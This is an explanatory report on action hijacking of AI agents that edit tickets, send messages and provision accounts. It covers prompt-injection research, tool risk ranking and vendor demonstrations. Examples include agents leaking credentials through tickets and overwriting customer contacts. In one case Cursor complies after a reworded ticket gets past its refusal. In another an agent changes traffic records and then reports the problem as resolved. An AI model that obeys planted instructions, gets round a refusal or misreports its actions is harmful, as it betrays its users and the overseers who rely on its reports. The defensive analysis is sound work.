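# Action hijacking of AI agents that create tickets, send messages and provision accounts or cloud resources

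## What action hijacking is and how it reaches a workflow agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often without a person watching each step. Companies connect these agents to their ticket queues, email, chat, staff accounts and cloud servers. Some tools only look things up, while write-capable tools change something outside the agent, such as a ticket, message, account or server. Action hijacking means causing an agent to use its own permissions to take an action that its owner or user did not want.

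The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is concerned with the same kind of agent. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sought advice only on agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". Such agents can also do damage without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses a separate term, "control incident", for serious breaches of an operator's controls that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. A hijacking differs from a control incident because someone wanted the action and had no right to it.

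In a hypothetical company of 2,000 people, twelve hold administrator accounts, which can change other accounts, roles or security settings. The company's service-desk agent handles 300 tickets and creates about five accounts a day.

### One ticket, step by step

A finance manager files a ticket to request an account for a new analyst who starts on Monday. The software around the model, usually called scaffolding, copies the ticket's text into the model's context, the single sequence of text that the model works from. The context already contains the company's instructions and a description of every tool the model can use.

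The model responds with a structured call that names a tool (create an account) and fills in the arguments (the analyst's name, department and start date). Nothing changes until the scaffolding executes the call. The result then goes back into the context, where it can influence later calls, such as those that add the analyst to the finance group, message the manager and close the ticket. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model only proposes a call, and the system around it still has to decide whether to allow it.

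That decision usually depends on the identity behind the call. The call to create an account goes to the identity provider, the system that holds the organisation's user accounts and controls who can sign in to what. The identity provider has no access to the manager's ticket. It checks the call's access token, a credential that lets software act for a particular account, normally for a limited time. What the account may do depends on its role, a named bundle of permissions such as "help-desk operator". An identity's permission scope is the full set of actions, objects, amounts and times that its authority covers. Real tokens carry a crude version of this scope. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary email scope permits sending but does not encode the recipient or the task.

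The agent may act under its own identity, with standing permissions that apply whatever the task, or under the identity of whoever started it. Either way, the token is valid whether a stranger's text or the finance manager's prompted the call.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from something it read

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing "unintended, harmful actions". (Action hijacking is a little broader, since it also covers a user who asks for something forbidden.) CAISI traces the weakness to the usual practice of combining the developer's trusted instructions and the task data into one input. An attacker therefore only needs to write something that looks like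 ordinary task data.

Older software had a similar flaw called SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Engineers fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents in a slot that the database never interprets as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such slot. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. David C concludes that nobody may ever fix prompt injection as fully as engineers fixed SQL injection.

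Developers label the parts of a model's input with tags that mark text as coming from, for example, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent those labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only from the tag's effect on that activity. Then they gave the models text that was written the way users write but tagged as tool output. In three of the models, the classifier put the probability that this was user text at 79 to 88%, when it should have been near zero if tags governed how a model represents text. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the measured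 confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Models are much better at deciding when to act if the surrounding software tells them where each document came from and what the user may do, but they still often get it wrong. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request and the same document, but they differ in one fact supplied by the software, such as whether the document's author is a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. The model should act in one scenario and refuse in the other. With that fact hidden, ten leading models got both scenarios right in 5.8% of pairs, which is random variation, since the two then look identical. When the software labelled each document's source and listed what the user may do, the figure rose to 49%. The tests ran in April and May 2026 and do not cover models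 released since.

The same researchers read the code of four open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and three related projects, and found that none gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's permissions. OpenClaw's security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator, so the finding is weak evidence about commercial service-desk products, but it is a good reason to ask a vendor exactly what the model receives.

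### Three routes to a hijacked action

In the simplest route, which needs no hidden text, an employee asks the agent for the administrator role or access to the payroll folder and gives a plausible reason. The agent grants the request when it should refuse. Surapani and colleagues class this as direct injection when a user's instruction overrides the operator's policy and reaches tools or data reserved for others.

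In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker may have no access to the agent itself. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. At a service desk, the instructions could arrive in an attachment, a web page that the agent opens to diagnose a fault, or an outside email that an employee has pasted into a genuine ticket.

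This is harder at a service desk than in the CV case, because the agent's job is to act on requests in tickets. It could not do that job under a rule that it must never obey anything it reads. Siu et al. include the same difficulty in their benchmark, where a document from a verified colleague may legitimately give the agent a task. The agent's owner needs to know who wrote each piece of text and what that person is entitled to ask for.

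In the third route, someone with few permissions stores the text in a ticket, a knowledge-base article or the agent's own memory, where it does nothing until a more privileged person runs the agent over it. Suppose one of the twelve administrators asks for a summary of the week's tickets. At 300 a day over five working days, the agent reads 1,500 tickets, and if it acts under the administrator's identity, it can use the administrator's permissions to carry out an instruction in any of them. Researchers have disclosed a case of this kind in ServiceNow, a widely used ticketing platform. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the general problem to weak control over where stored data came from, which lets planted text resurface later as trusted context. Planted text may be most dangerous in the agent's memory. Surapani and colleagues cite experiments in which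 agents were more vulnerable to instructions planted in memory than to direct ones, because the model treated the old entry as established.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

Security engineers knew this pattern long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

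Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and its user's, and could not keep them apart. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler would not need to use its own authority on the user's behalf.

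A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. The service-desk agent closely fits this description because it holds the company's permissions, works for whoever files a ticket, and receives instructions from both in one context. It is a worse deputy than the compiler because its choices are probabilistic and the attacker's request can appear anywhere in the text it reads. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using them where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Hardy's remedy applies to the permissions, so it does not depend on the deputy recognizing the trick. Surapani and colleagues think that capabilities could block this attack path entirely, but they found no agent framework that applies them from end to end.

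The companion idea, the principle of least privilege, is older still. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. A university security course was still teaching from that page in 2017 (Levchenko, *Principles*). At the example company, if each new account comes from its own ticket, about one ticket in sixty requires permission to create accounts. An agent that always holds this permission also has it while reading the other 295 tickets of the day. Least privilege shrinks the agent's reach, meaning everything that a hijacked agent could change with the permissions it holds, but it does not make the model harder to fool.

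On the same page, Saltzer and Schroeder call for a check on every access to every object, which they say requires "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". A language model that reads text from several sources together is far from reliable at identifying which source a request came from.

### Injection as a bypass of authorisation

Surapani and colleagues extend the comparison with the confused deputy and argue that prompt injection is best understood as a way around authorisation, whereas the usual view treats it as a language problem that calls for a better filter or a better-trained model. An agent needs permission to use a tool such as a ticket queue, but the queue also contains text written by people nobody has vetted. When the model treats some of that text as an instruction, the attacker initiates the action and the agent carries it out with the user's authority.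 The harm depends much more on how much authority was available at that moment than on how sophisticated the wording was. Even a perfect filter could detect only the presence of untrusted text, not whether anyone had authorised the account requested in it.

This argument comes from a literature review, not an experiment, but others working separately have reached much the same conclusion. David C tells designers to assume that an injection could be as damaging as handing the attacker the agent's tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public code of three widely used toolkits (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) to see what happens after a model emits a call. All three limit which tools the model can use, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. A correctly formatted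 payment to the wrong account therefore goes through unless the company building the agent has added its own check. Mellafe Zuvic also proposes a product-like remedy, a per-call check that runs outside the model, but the audit rests on fixed versions of code that anyone can read.

David C relays the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This works well for an assistant that summarises email, but it is harder to apply at a service desk, where the agent exists to use authority that its requesters lack. The finance manager filed a ticket because they cannot create accounts themselves. Somebody at the company therefore has to write down which requests, from whom, justify which actions, and no access-control product supplies that list.

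Detecting whether an outsider's memo caused a call is also technically difficult. A lookup can settle only whether a given user may take a given action. As Siu and colleagues note, identifying the cause requires the system to track which content led to which action. They also calculated that a perfect check, blocking every unauthorised call in their tests, would raise the share of pairs that came out right from 49% to only 63%. In the remaining 37%, the model failed to carry out a legitimate request, and a check outside the model cannot supply the missing call.

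## Listing an agent's tools and ranking them by possible damage

A company can work out how much damage a hijacked agent could do before it knows how easy the agent is to hijack, because the damage depends on tools and permissions that the company chose and can look up. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, recommends starting with those tools and permissions. When OWASP (2026) announced its latest list of risks for language-model applications, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, advised security teams to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to enforce limits on what it can reach.

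### Making the list

The list of tools should come from the running system, because a design document covers only what someone meant to include. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes how agents end up with more access than they need. A developer picks a ready-made tool for reading documents, and the tool can also change and delete them. A team replaces a trial plugin with a better one but leaves the old one connected. A tool meant only to read a database uses an account that can also insert, update and delete records.

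Each tool's entry needs the functions it offers the model, the permissions of the identity behind it, and whether anyone has to approve a call. These correspond to what OWASP calls excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Some tools, such as one that runs any command on a computer or controls a web browser, have no fixed set of functions. OWASP advises replacing these with narrower tools. Until then, the safe entry for such a tool is the worst thing its identity could do.

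A second list covers every source of text that reaches the model and who can write to each source. Only one of the service-desk agent's eight tools is for reading, but a ticket can contain comments, attachments and pasted emails. Any of the 2,000 employees can file a ticket, and so can anyone who has the desk's email address if the desk turns incoming email into tickets. The other tools also return text, such as an error message or the name a colleague gave a server. If the software reliably records who wrote each piece of text, the company can list the authors separately. Otherwise, the whole source deserves only as much trust as the least trusted person who can write to it.

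### Four questions for each write

For each write-capable tool, the owner asks four questions about the worst call that the permissions allow:

1. Can the company undo it?
2. How many people or systems does one call touch?
3. Does the change outlast the session, meaning the single run in which the agent made it?
4. Does it create new authority, so that someone can now do things they could not do before?

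The table applies them to the service-desk agent, with the most dangerous tool at the top. It assumes the company has not yet restricted any tool to particular accounts, roles or recipients.

| Rank | Tool | Can the company undo it? | What can one call touch? | Outlasts the session? | New authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assign role | The role, yes; what its holder did meanwhile, perhaps not | One account, or all 2,000 through an administrator role | Yes | Yes |
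| 2 | Reset password | The password, yes; what an intruder did meanwhile, perhaps not | One account, or all 2,000 if it belongs to an administrator | Yes | Yes, if an outsider gets the new password |
| 3 | Create account | The account, yes; what its user copied, no | Everything that ordinary staff can open | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Create cloud resource | Mostly, but the bill remains | One server and whatever it can connect to | Yes | Yes, if the server has permissions of its own |
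| 5 | Send email | No | Anyone with an email address | Yes | No |
| 6 | Post chat message | Partly, since people may have read it | Up to 2,000 people | Yes | No |
| 7 | Update ticket | Yes, from the ticket's history | One ticket and its readers | Yes | No, unless other software treats the ticket as an approval |
| 8 | Read ticket | Nothing to undo | Nothing changes | No | No |

Tools that can grant new authority rank highest, because someone who has obtained an administrator role no longer needs the agent and can do everything else in the table directly. The order of the other tools is a matter of judgement. A company with an unlimited cloud budget might put the cloud tool second, and one that handles legal correspondence might move email up.

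The password reset tool is probably the easiest to underrate, because service desks reset passwords all day. Nearly every reset is for one of the 1,988 people who are not administrators. But if the tool also works on the twelve administrators, it is almost as dangerous as the tool that assigns roles.

The third question doesn't help rank the seven writes, because all of them have lasting effects. It becomes useful when the company redesigns a tool. For example, if nobody notices an attacker until the next morning, a role that expires after an hour is much less useful to them than one that doesn't expire.

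Rating tools one at a time also misses the damage they can do together. The tool for reading tickets is harmless by the four questions, but an agent that also has the email tool can send private information from those tickets outside the company. An agent that can create accounts and assign roles can create a new administrator. Okta, which sells identity software, describes an agent's access as a "composite permission surface", in which individually authorised steps become dangerous in sequence. After ranking the tools, the owner should check what each pair can do together.

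### What a hijack would cost

The expected yearly loss is the number of successful hijacks expected in a year multiplied by the damage from each. The money figures and hijack rates here are invented, and the currency does not matter.

Two simplified versions of the service-desk agent can read and edit tickets, and one can also assign roles. In this example, a hijack costs 1,000,000 if the attacker can obtain an administrator role. If the attacker can only edit tickets, the hijack costs 100, which covers paying someone to find and restore the altered tickets.

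| Expected hijacks | Loss a year if the agent can also assign roles | Loss a year if it can only edit tickets |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| One in 100 years | 10,000 | 1 |

A model that is 100 times harder to hijack cuts the first agent's expected loss from 1,000,000 to 10,000. Removing the role tool cuts it to 100 without any change of model. To match that with the role tool in place, the model would have to be 10,000 times harder to hijack. More generally, removing a tool reduces the expected loss more than improving the model does whenever the ratio of the loss with the tool to the loss without it is larger than the improvement. Here the ratio is 10,000, so even if the invented figures overstate it by a factor of fifty, removing the tool is still more effective than making the model 100 times harder to hijack.

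The calculation assumes that every hijacker chooses the role tool. If only one in ten did, the first agent's expected loss would be 100,090, still about a thousand times the loss without the tool. Expected loss is also an average, so it doesn't show how large a single loss could be. An expected loss of 10,000 a year means roughly a 1% chance each year of losing 1,000,000, which matters to a company that could not survive losing that much.

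Removing the tool also costs money, because staff then have to assign the roles. Suppose each of the five new accounts a day needs one role, and assigning it takes three minutes of staff time at 50 an hour. Over 250 working days that comes to 62.5 hours, or 3,125 a year. Doing this work by hand would save the company money if hijacks happened more often than about once in 320 years.

Removing only the role tool from the full eight-tool agent would reduce the expected loss much less. If the agent can still reset an administrator's password, an attacker can still get administrator access, and the expected loss stays close to 1,000,000. The company gets the saving only once it has removed or restricted every tool that can give an attacker that access.

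### Are write-capable agents the highest-risk targets?

Much recent security writing assumes that an agent's tools limit what a hijacker can make it do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that an agent can act on malicious instructions only if it has tools. Microsoft (2026) similarly distinguishes AI that reads content and produces text, where an injection can bias a summary, from agents that take actions.

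Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's newest ranking, published in August 2026. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the incident data agree more clearly on this risk than on any other. But OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever made the model go wrong, including its own mistakes, so the ranking is weak evidence of how often attackers hijack agents.

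Prompt injection comes first in the practitioners' ranking but would not make the top ten by raw incident count. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard and few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were uncommon.

The best counterexample is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's email and documents. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw and disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker outside the company sent an email containing instructions. When Copilot later read that email while working for the recipient, it gathered other internal data and put it into a web request that the attacker could observe, without changing any of the company's files. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the user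 did not have to click anything, because the program displaying Copilot's answer made the request automatically.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both classified it as information disclosure. Microsoft fixed it and knew of no attack on a customer. The same paper describes a similar demonstration, Shadowleak, against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. In that demonstration, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it in its own records.

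A leak also rates badly on the first of the four questions, because it can't be undone once an outsider has read the payroll file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives rough evidence that reading data can be riskier than making changes. Anthropic had its model Claude score the risk of nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, compared with 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications and 2.2 for autonomous cryptocurrency trading. The scores are one model's estimates, and Anthropic treats them as useful only for comparison.

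The claim holds only under two conditions. First, "write" has to include anything that sends information out, even a request for an image, and by that standard Copilot was never read-only. Second, the agents being compared have to read the same text and data, so that an extra write tool only adds to what a hijacker can do. The claim often fails when agents read different things. For example, an agent that can only edit tickets is a much poorer target than a "read-only" assistant that has access to the payroll folder and a way to send information out.

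### How the published rules of thumb compare

The four questions are for ranking individual tools. Most well-known published rules are better suited to judging whether an agent as a whole has too much power.

OWASP's excessive agency test checks whether an agent has more power than its job requires. Its main example is an assistant that summarises a user's email but can also send it, so a malicious message could make it forward private mail to an attacker. OWASP's remedies are a tool that can only read mail, a read-only permission on the mail account, or a rule that the user must press "send". It adds that logging and limits on the number of calls can reduce the damage but will not prevent it. The test is good for finding surplus tools but less helpful with tools that are both necessary and dangerous, such as those a service desk needs to assign roles. For these, OWASP relies on human approval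 and on checks in the systems that receive the calls.

OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce with an example incident for most entries. It is a catalogue of ways for things to go wrong:

- goal hijack, where they place EchoLeak
- tool misuse
- abuse of identity and privilege
- compromised suppliers
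- unexpected code execution
- poisoned memory or context
- insecure messages between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in the agent
- rogue agents

One hijacked ticket that leads to a new administrator could fall under all of the first three causes. The list is therefore useful for checking whether a review has overlooked a cause, but the owner can't use it to decide which tool to remove first.

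The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has a much shorter test. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because an agent with all three can leak the data. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers had found such flaws and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data could get out. These fixes are encouraging for anyone who works on permissions because they did not depend on a model that was harder to fool. But vendors cannot do the same for a company that connects its own mixture of tools.

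The trifecta wrongly passes one of the simplified agents above, the one with the expected loss of 1,000,000. That agent can edit tickets and assign roles but has no email tool, so if outsiders cannot read the tickets, it has no direct way to communicate externally. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes a broader rule from Meta for that reason.

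Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Under the rule, an agent that needs all three must not run autonomously and requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation". This applies to an agent that assigns roles, and also to one that only edits tickets if the tickets contain anything private, because an edit is a change of state. The rule treats both agents the same, although one could do ten thousand times as much damage as the other. Taken literally, it could require someone to approve all 300 ticket updates a day, and a tired approver is less likely to notice the one role assignment that matters.

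Willison also objected that Meta's original diagram marked any pair of properties as "safe", including untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state. He pointed out that this pair can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it means that applying the rule depends mainly on deciding which systems are sensitive. At a company that relies on its ticket queue, the queue may be one of them.

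A commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) identifies a problem with Meta's own example of an email assistant. The inbox counts as private data and spam counts as untrustworthy input, but spam arrives in that same inbox, so something has to tell the two apart. Accepting mail only from trusted senders, as Meta suggests, would help protect a service desk against outsiders, but not against a dishonest employee or an honest one who pastes in a stranger's text. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it does not address excessive privileges.

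The rules work best in sequence. The excessive agency test removes tools nobody needs, and the trifecta and the Rule of Two then expose dangerous combinations among the rest. The four questions help decide which of the remaining calls a person should review.

### What deployed agents can do

Nobody seems to have published the share of deployed agents that have write access. The closest measurements are of the tools developers download and the calls agents make.

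Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting tools to agents. Stein sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something. The last group's share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period. Download figures were available for about 42,000 of the tools, and a download does not show that an agent ever called the tool. The collection also leaves out private tools, which a company might well build for its own service desk.

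The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer. These open-ended tools are the hardest to rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, reports that 95% of downloads of general-purpose tools were of tools that can act. The number of tool servers that can make payments also rose, from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

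Stein's method of rating the stakes would not suit an individual company. It rates each tool by a standard score for how much decisions matter in the occupation the tool supports, and computer systems administration scores medium. A tool that assigns administrator roles could therefore get the same rating as one that edits documents.

Anthropic's study examined 998,481 actual tool calls from customers using its models in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Claude also made these classifications, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, which means at least a quarter of the calls probably ran with no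 person involved.

The 0.8% figure for irreversible calls is less reassuring than it looks. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times, and Anthropic could not tell real work from tests. Irreversibility is only one of the four questions. An administrator can revoke a role in seconds, so a call that assigned one might well count as reversible. The study also counted what agents did, which may be much less than what they could do.

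The share of irreversible actions also depends heavily on the agent's job. Suppose the service-desk agent handles 300 tickets a day and makes four calls per ticket, one of which emails the requester. At Anthropic's average rate, about ten of those 1,200 calls would be irreversible. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. If emails to employees count too, at least 300 of the calls are irreversible, or at least a quarter of the total.

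## What hijacked tickets and messages can do

In the ranking of the service-desk agent's eight tools, posting a chat message came sixth and updating a ticket seventh. Those low rankings depend on what happens after the agent calls the tool. Outsiders can often write in tickets the agent can change, so a hijacked agent can use a ticket to pass data out or leave instructions for whoever opens it next. A message from the agent carries the company's authority, and employees and other agents may act on it.

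Most published cases are demonstrations by companies that sell protection against such attacks. They are good evidence of what a hijacked agent can do in a particular product, but not of how often criminals hijack agents.

### Tickets as a way in and a way out

The security company Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated an attack on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's service-desk product. An outsider files a support ticket that contains planted instructions, and an employee later has an AI assistant process it. The assistant works with the employee's permissions, so it can read internal data that the outsider cannot, and it writes that data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes this as a proof of concept, not an attack on a real customer.

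An agent without an email tool can therefore still send information out of the company if it can edit tickets that outsiders read. At a service desk that answers customers or suppliers through tickets, updating a ticket belongs next to sending email in the ranking.

In August 2025, Zenity found a similar loop with Cursor, an AI code editor that developers can connect to Jira. Many companies automatically copy tickets from a customer-support system into Jira, so a stranger's email to the support address can end up in the developers' queue. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a demonstration in which a developer asked Cursor to handle such a ticket, and Cursor searched the project for stored credentials. It could then send them out in a web request or post them as a comment on the ticket. If the two systems sync both ways, the comment goes back to the stranger.

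Cursor refused the first attempts but complied after the researcher reworded the ticket. The attack also needs auto-run mode, in which Cursor acts without asking the developer to approve each step. Zenity Labs says this setting is common because approving every call is exhausting. In a second test, which targeted credentials stored elsewhere on the computer, the researcher had turned auto-run off as a precaution. Cursor prepared the request to send the credentials but did not send it.

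Cursor's developers replied that this was a "known issue" and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. That advice is hard to follow with a ticket queue, which exists to take in text from other people. According to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, Zenity listed the Cursor weakness among those that vendors had marked "won't fix". Zenity also says it found hundreds of mailboxes that automatically open Jira tickets, but that count doesn't show how many of the companies behind them let Cursor read those tickets.

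### Changing a record that other people rely on

Zenity's demonstration on Salesforce, also from August 2025, changed data instead of stealing it. Companies use Salesforce to keep customer records and track support requests, which it calls cases. Its assistant, Einstein, had an unusual protection against instructions hidden in a case. The model chose which tool to call, but the software showed the tool's result directly to the employee without passing it through the model. Hidden instructions should therefore have had no effect, but Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* explains that the result stayed in the conversation and the model read it as soon as the employee asked a follow-up question.

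The attacker submitted several cases through a public web form that required no login. When a salesperson asked Einstein for the open cases and then asked an ordinary question about one of them, Einstein overwrote the email address of every customer contact. The screen showed only the first three cases, so the salesperson may not have seen the attacker's. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* adds that the new addresses were all at the attacker's domain and contained the original addresses in encoded form. The attacker could therefore tell which customer each diverted email was for.

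Each edit seems mild on the four questions used to rank the tools, because it affects one contact, grants no authority and is easy to reverse if the company has kept the old address. The edits did damage because they were repeated across every contact and employees, trusting the new addresses, sent mail that could not be recovered by restoring the records.

Salesforce's Einstein cannot change records by default. Customers have to add an action that can, which Zenity Labs says takes two clicks. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the notes that accompanied Zenity's conference talk, reports hundreds of exposed web forms. This is Zenity's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of the customers with exposed forms had added such an action.

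Zenity Labs wrote that the attack "still works" and that Salesforce had given no date for a fix. Salesforce, however, told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the specific issue on July 11, 2025, several weeks before the talk.

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity used another kind of public Salesforce form to hijack an agent in Agentforce, Salesforce's newer line of agents. The agent leaked company names and deal sizes, and it got around a Salesforce control on outgoing links. Salesforce repaired that control on August 18, 2026, but attackers can still reach agents through public forms, which are meant to accept text from strangers.

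### Messages that people trust

A hijacked assistant can do harm without changing any record, by giving a person false information. In another of Zenity's 2025 demonstrations, a user of Google's Gemini asked for a supplier's bank details and received the attacker's. The attacker had planted the instructions in an email or calendar invitation. The attack relied on the user, rather than Gemini, to make the payment. *Pwn the Enterprise* compares the hijacked assistant to a malicious insider. Google told SecurityWeek that it had recently deployed layered defences that fix this type of issue, and that real attackers rarely use the technique.

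A hijacked service-desk agent is probably more likely to fool employees than a stranger's email, because they expect the service desk to ask them to reset a password or approve a sign-in. Suppose the agent asks all twelve administrators to approve a sign-in, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing, a figure invented for illustration. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is about 46%. The attacker may then have administrator access, even though the agent used only its chat tool.

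### Messages that other agents trust

In June 2026 the security company Tenet showed how attackers can steer coding agents by planting text in Sentry, a service that collects software error reports. Websites that use Sentry publish a key that lets visitors' browsers submit errors, so anyone can submit one. Tenet submitted fake reports containing a "fix" laid out like Sentry's own guidance. When a developer asked an agent to deal with the open errors, the agent ran Tenet's code with the developer's permissions. Muncaster (2026), in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, three widely used coding agents.

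Telling the agents to distrust outside data did not help. Barak Sternberg, whose team at Tenet did the work, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent treats the planted fix as the conclusion of its own investigation, so it never applies the warning. This is an interpretation, not a measurement, but it fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's style can influence a model more than the tag on it.

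Tenet's work falls somewhere between a demonstration and an attack. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, agents at more than 100 companies ran the test code, including one at a Fortune 100 technology firm. Tenet also counts 2,388 organisations as exposed, but this is much weaker evidence because it shows only that their public keys could be used to plant fake reports. A hijack also requires an agent that reads the reports and can run commands.

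The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3. Sentry added a filter for one specific piece of text but declined to make a deeper fix, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry has a point, because it can't control what a customer's agent does with an error report. But the filter offers little protection against an attacker who words the report differently.

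Tenet's follow-up in August added a second agent to the chain. *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) describes how Sentry's own AI, Seer, read a fake report and repeated the planted fix as its own finding. A coding agent then trusted the finding and ran the code. Labelling each text with its source would not have helped the coding agent much, because the label "from Seer" would have been true but would have hidden that a stranger supplied the content.

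The same research covers Cloudflare, whose firewall blocks suspicious web requests and logs them. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent follows instructions in one of them and changes the records that direct the company's web traffic and email. It then reports the problem as resolved, which gives the analyst a reason to stop looking. Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code in the setup that Cloudflare recommends.

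Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500 is vulnerable deserves more doubt. Alongside it, Coker reports that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, another monitoring service that Tenet tested. These figures do not show how many of the companies have connected an agent that can both read the logs and change anything important.

### A real attack that went further than the agent's permissions

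Cline is an open-source coding tool with millions of installations. In December 2025 its developers added an agent to answer issues, the public tickets that users file on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing an issue. *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, the researcher who found the weakness, explains that the agent had a restricted GitHub token and no credentials for publishing software. But it could run commands, and it shared a storage area with a nightly automated job that did have those credentials. A hijacked agent could leave altered files in that area, and the job would pick them up on its next run.

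On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that the release was available for about eight hours and that its only change was to install the agent system OpenClaw on users' computers. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline says it found nothing malicious in the release. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

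The unauthorised release certainly happened, but it is slightly less certain that a hijack caused it. The LWN item states as fact that a planted issue title was the cause. The AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" got in that way, and adnanthekhan calls it the most obvious path but has not confirmed it.

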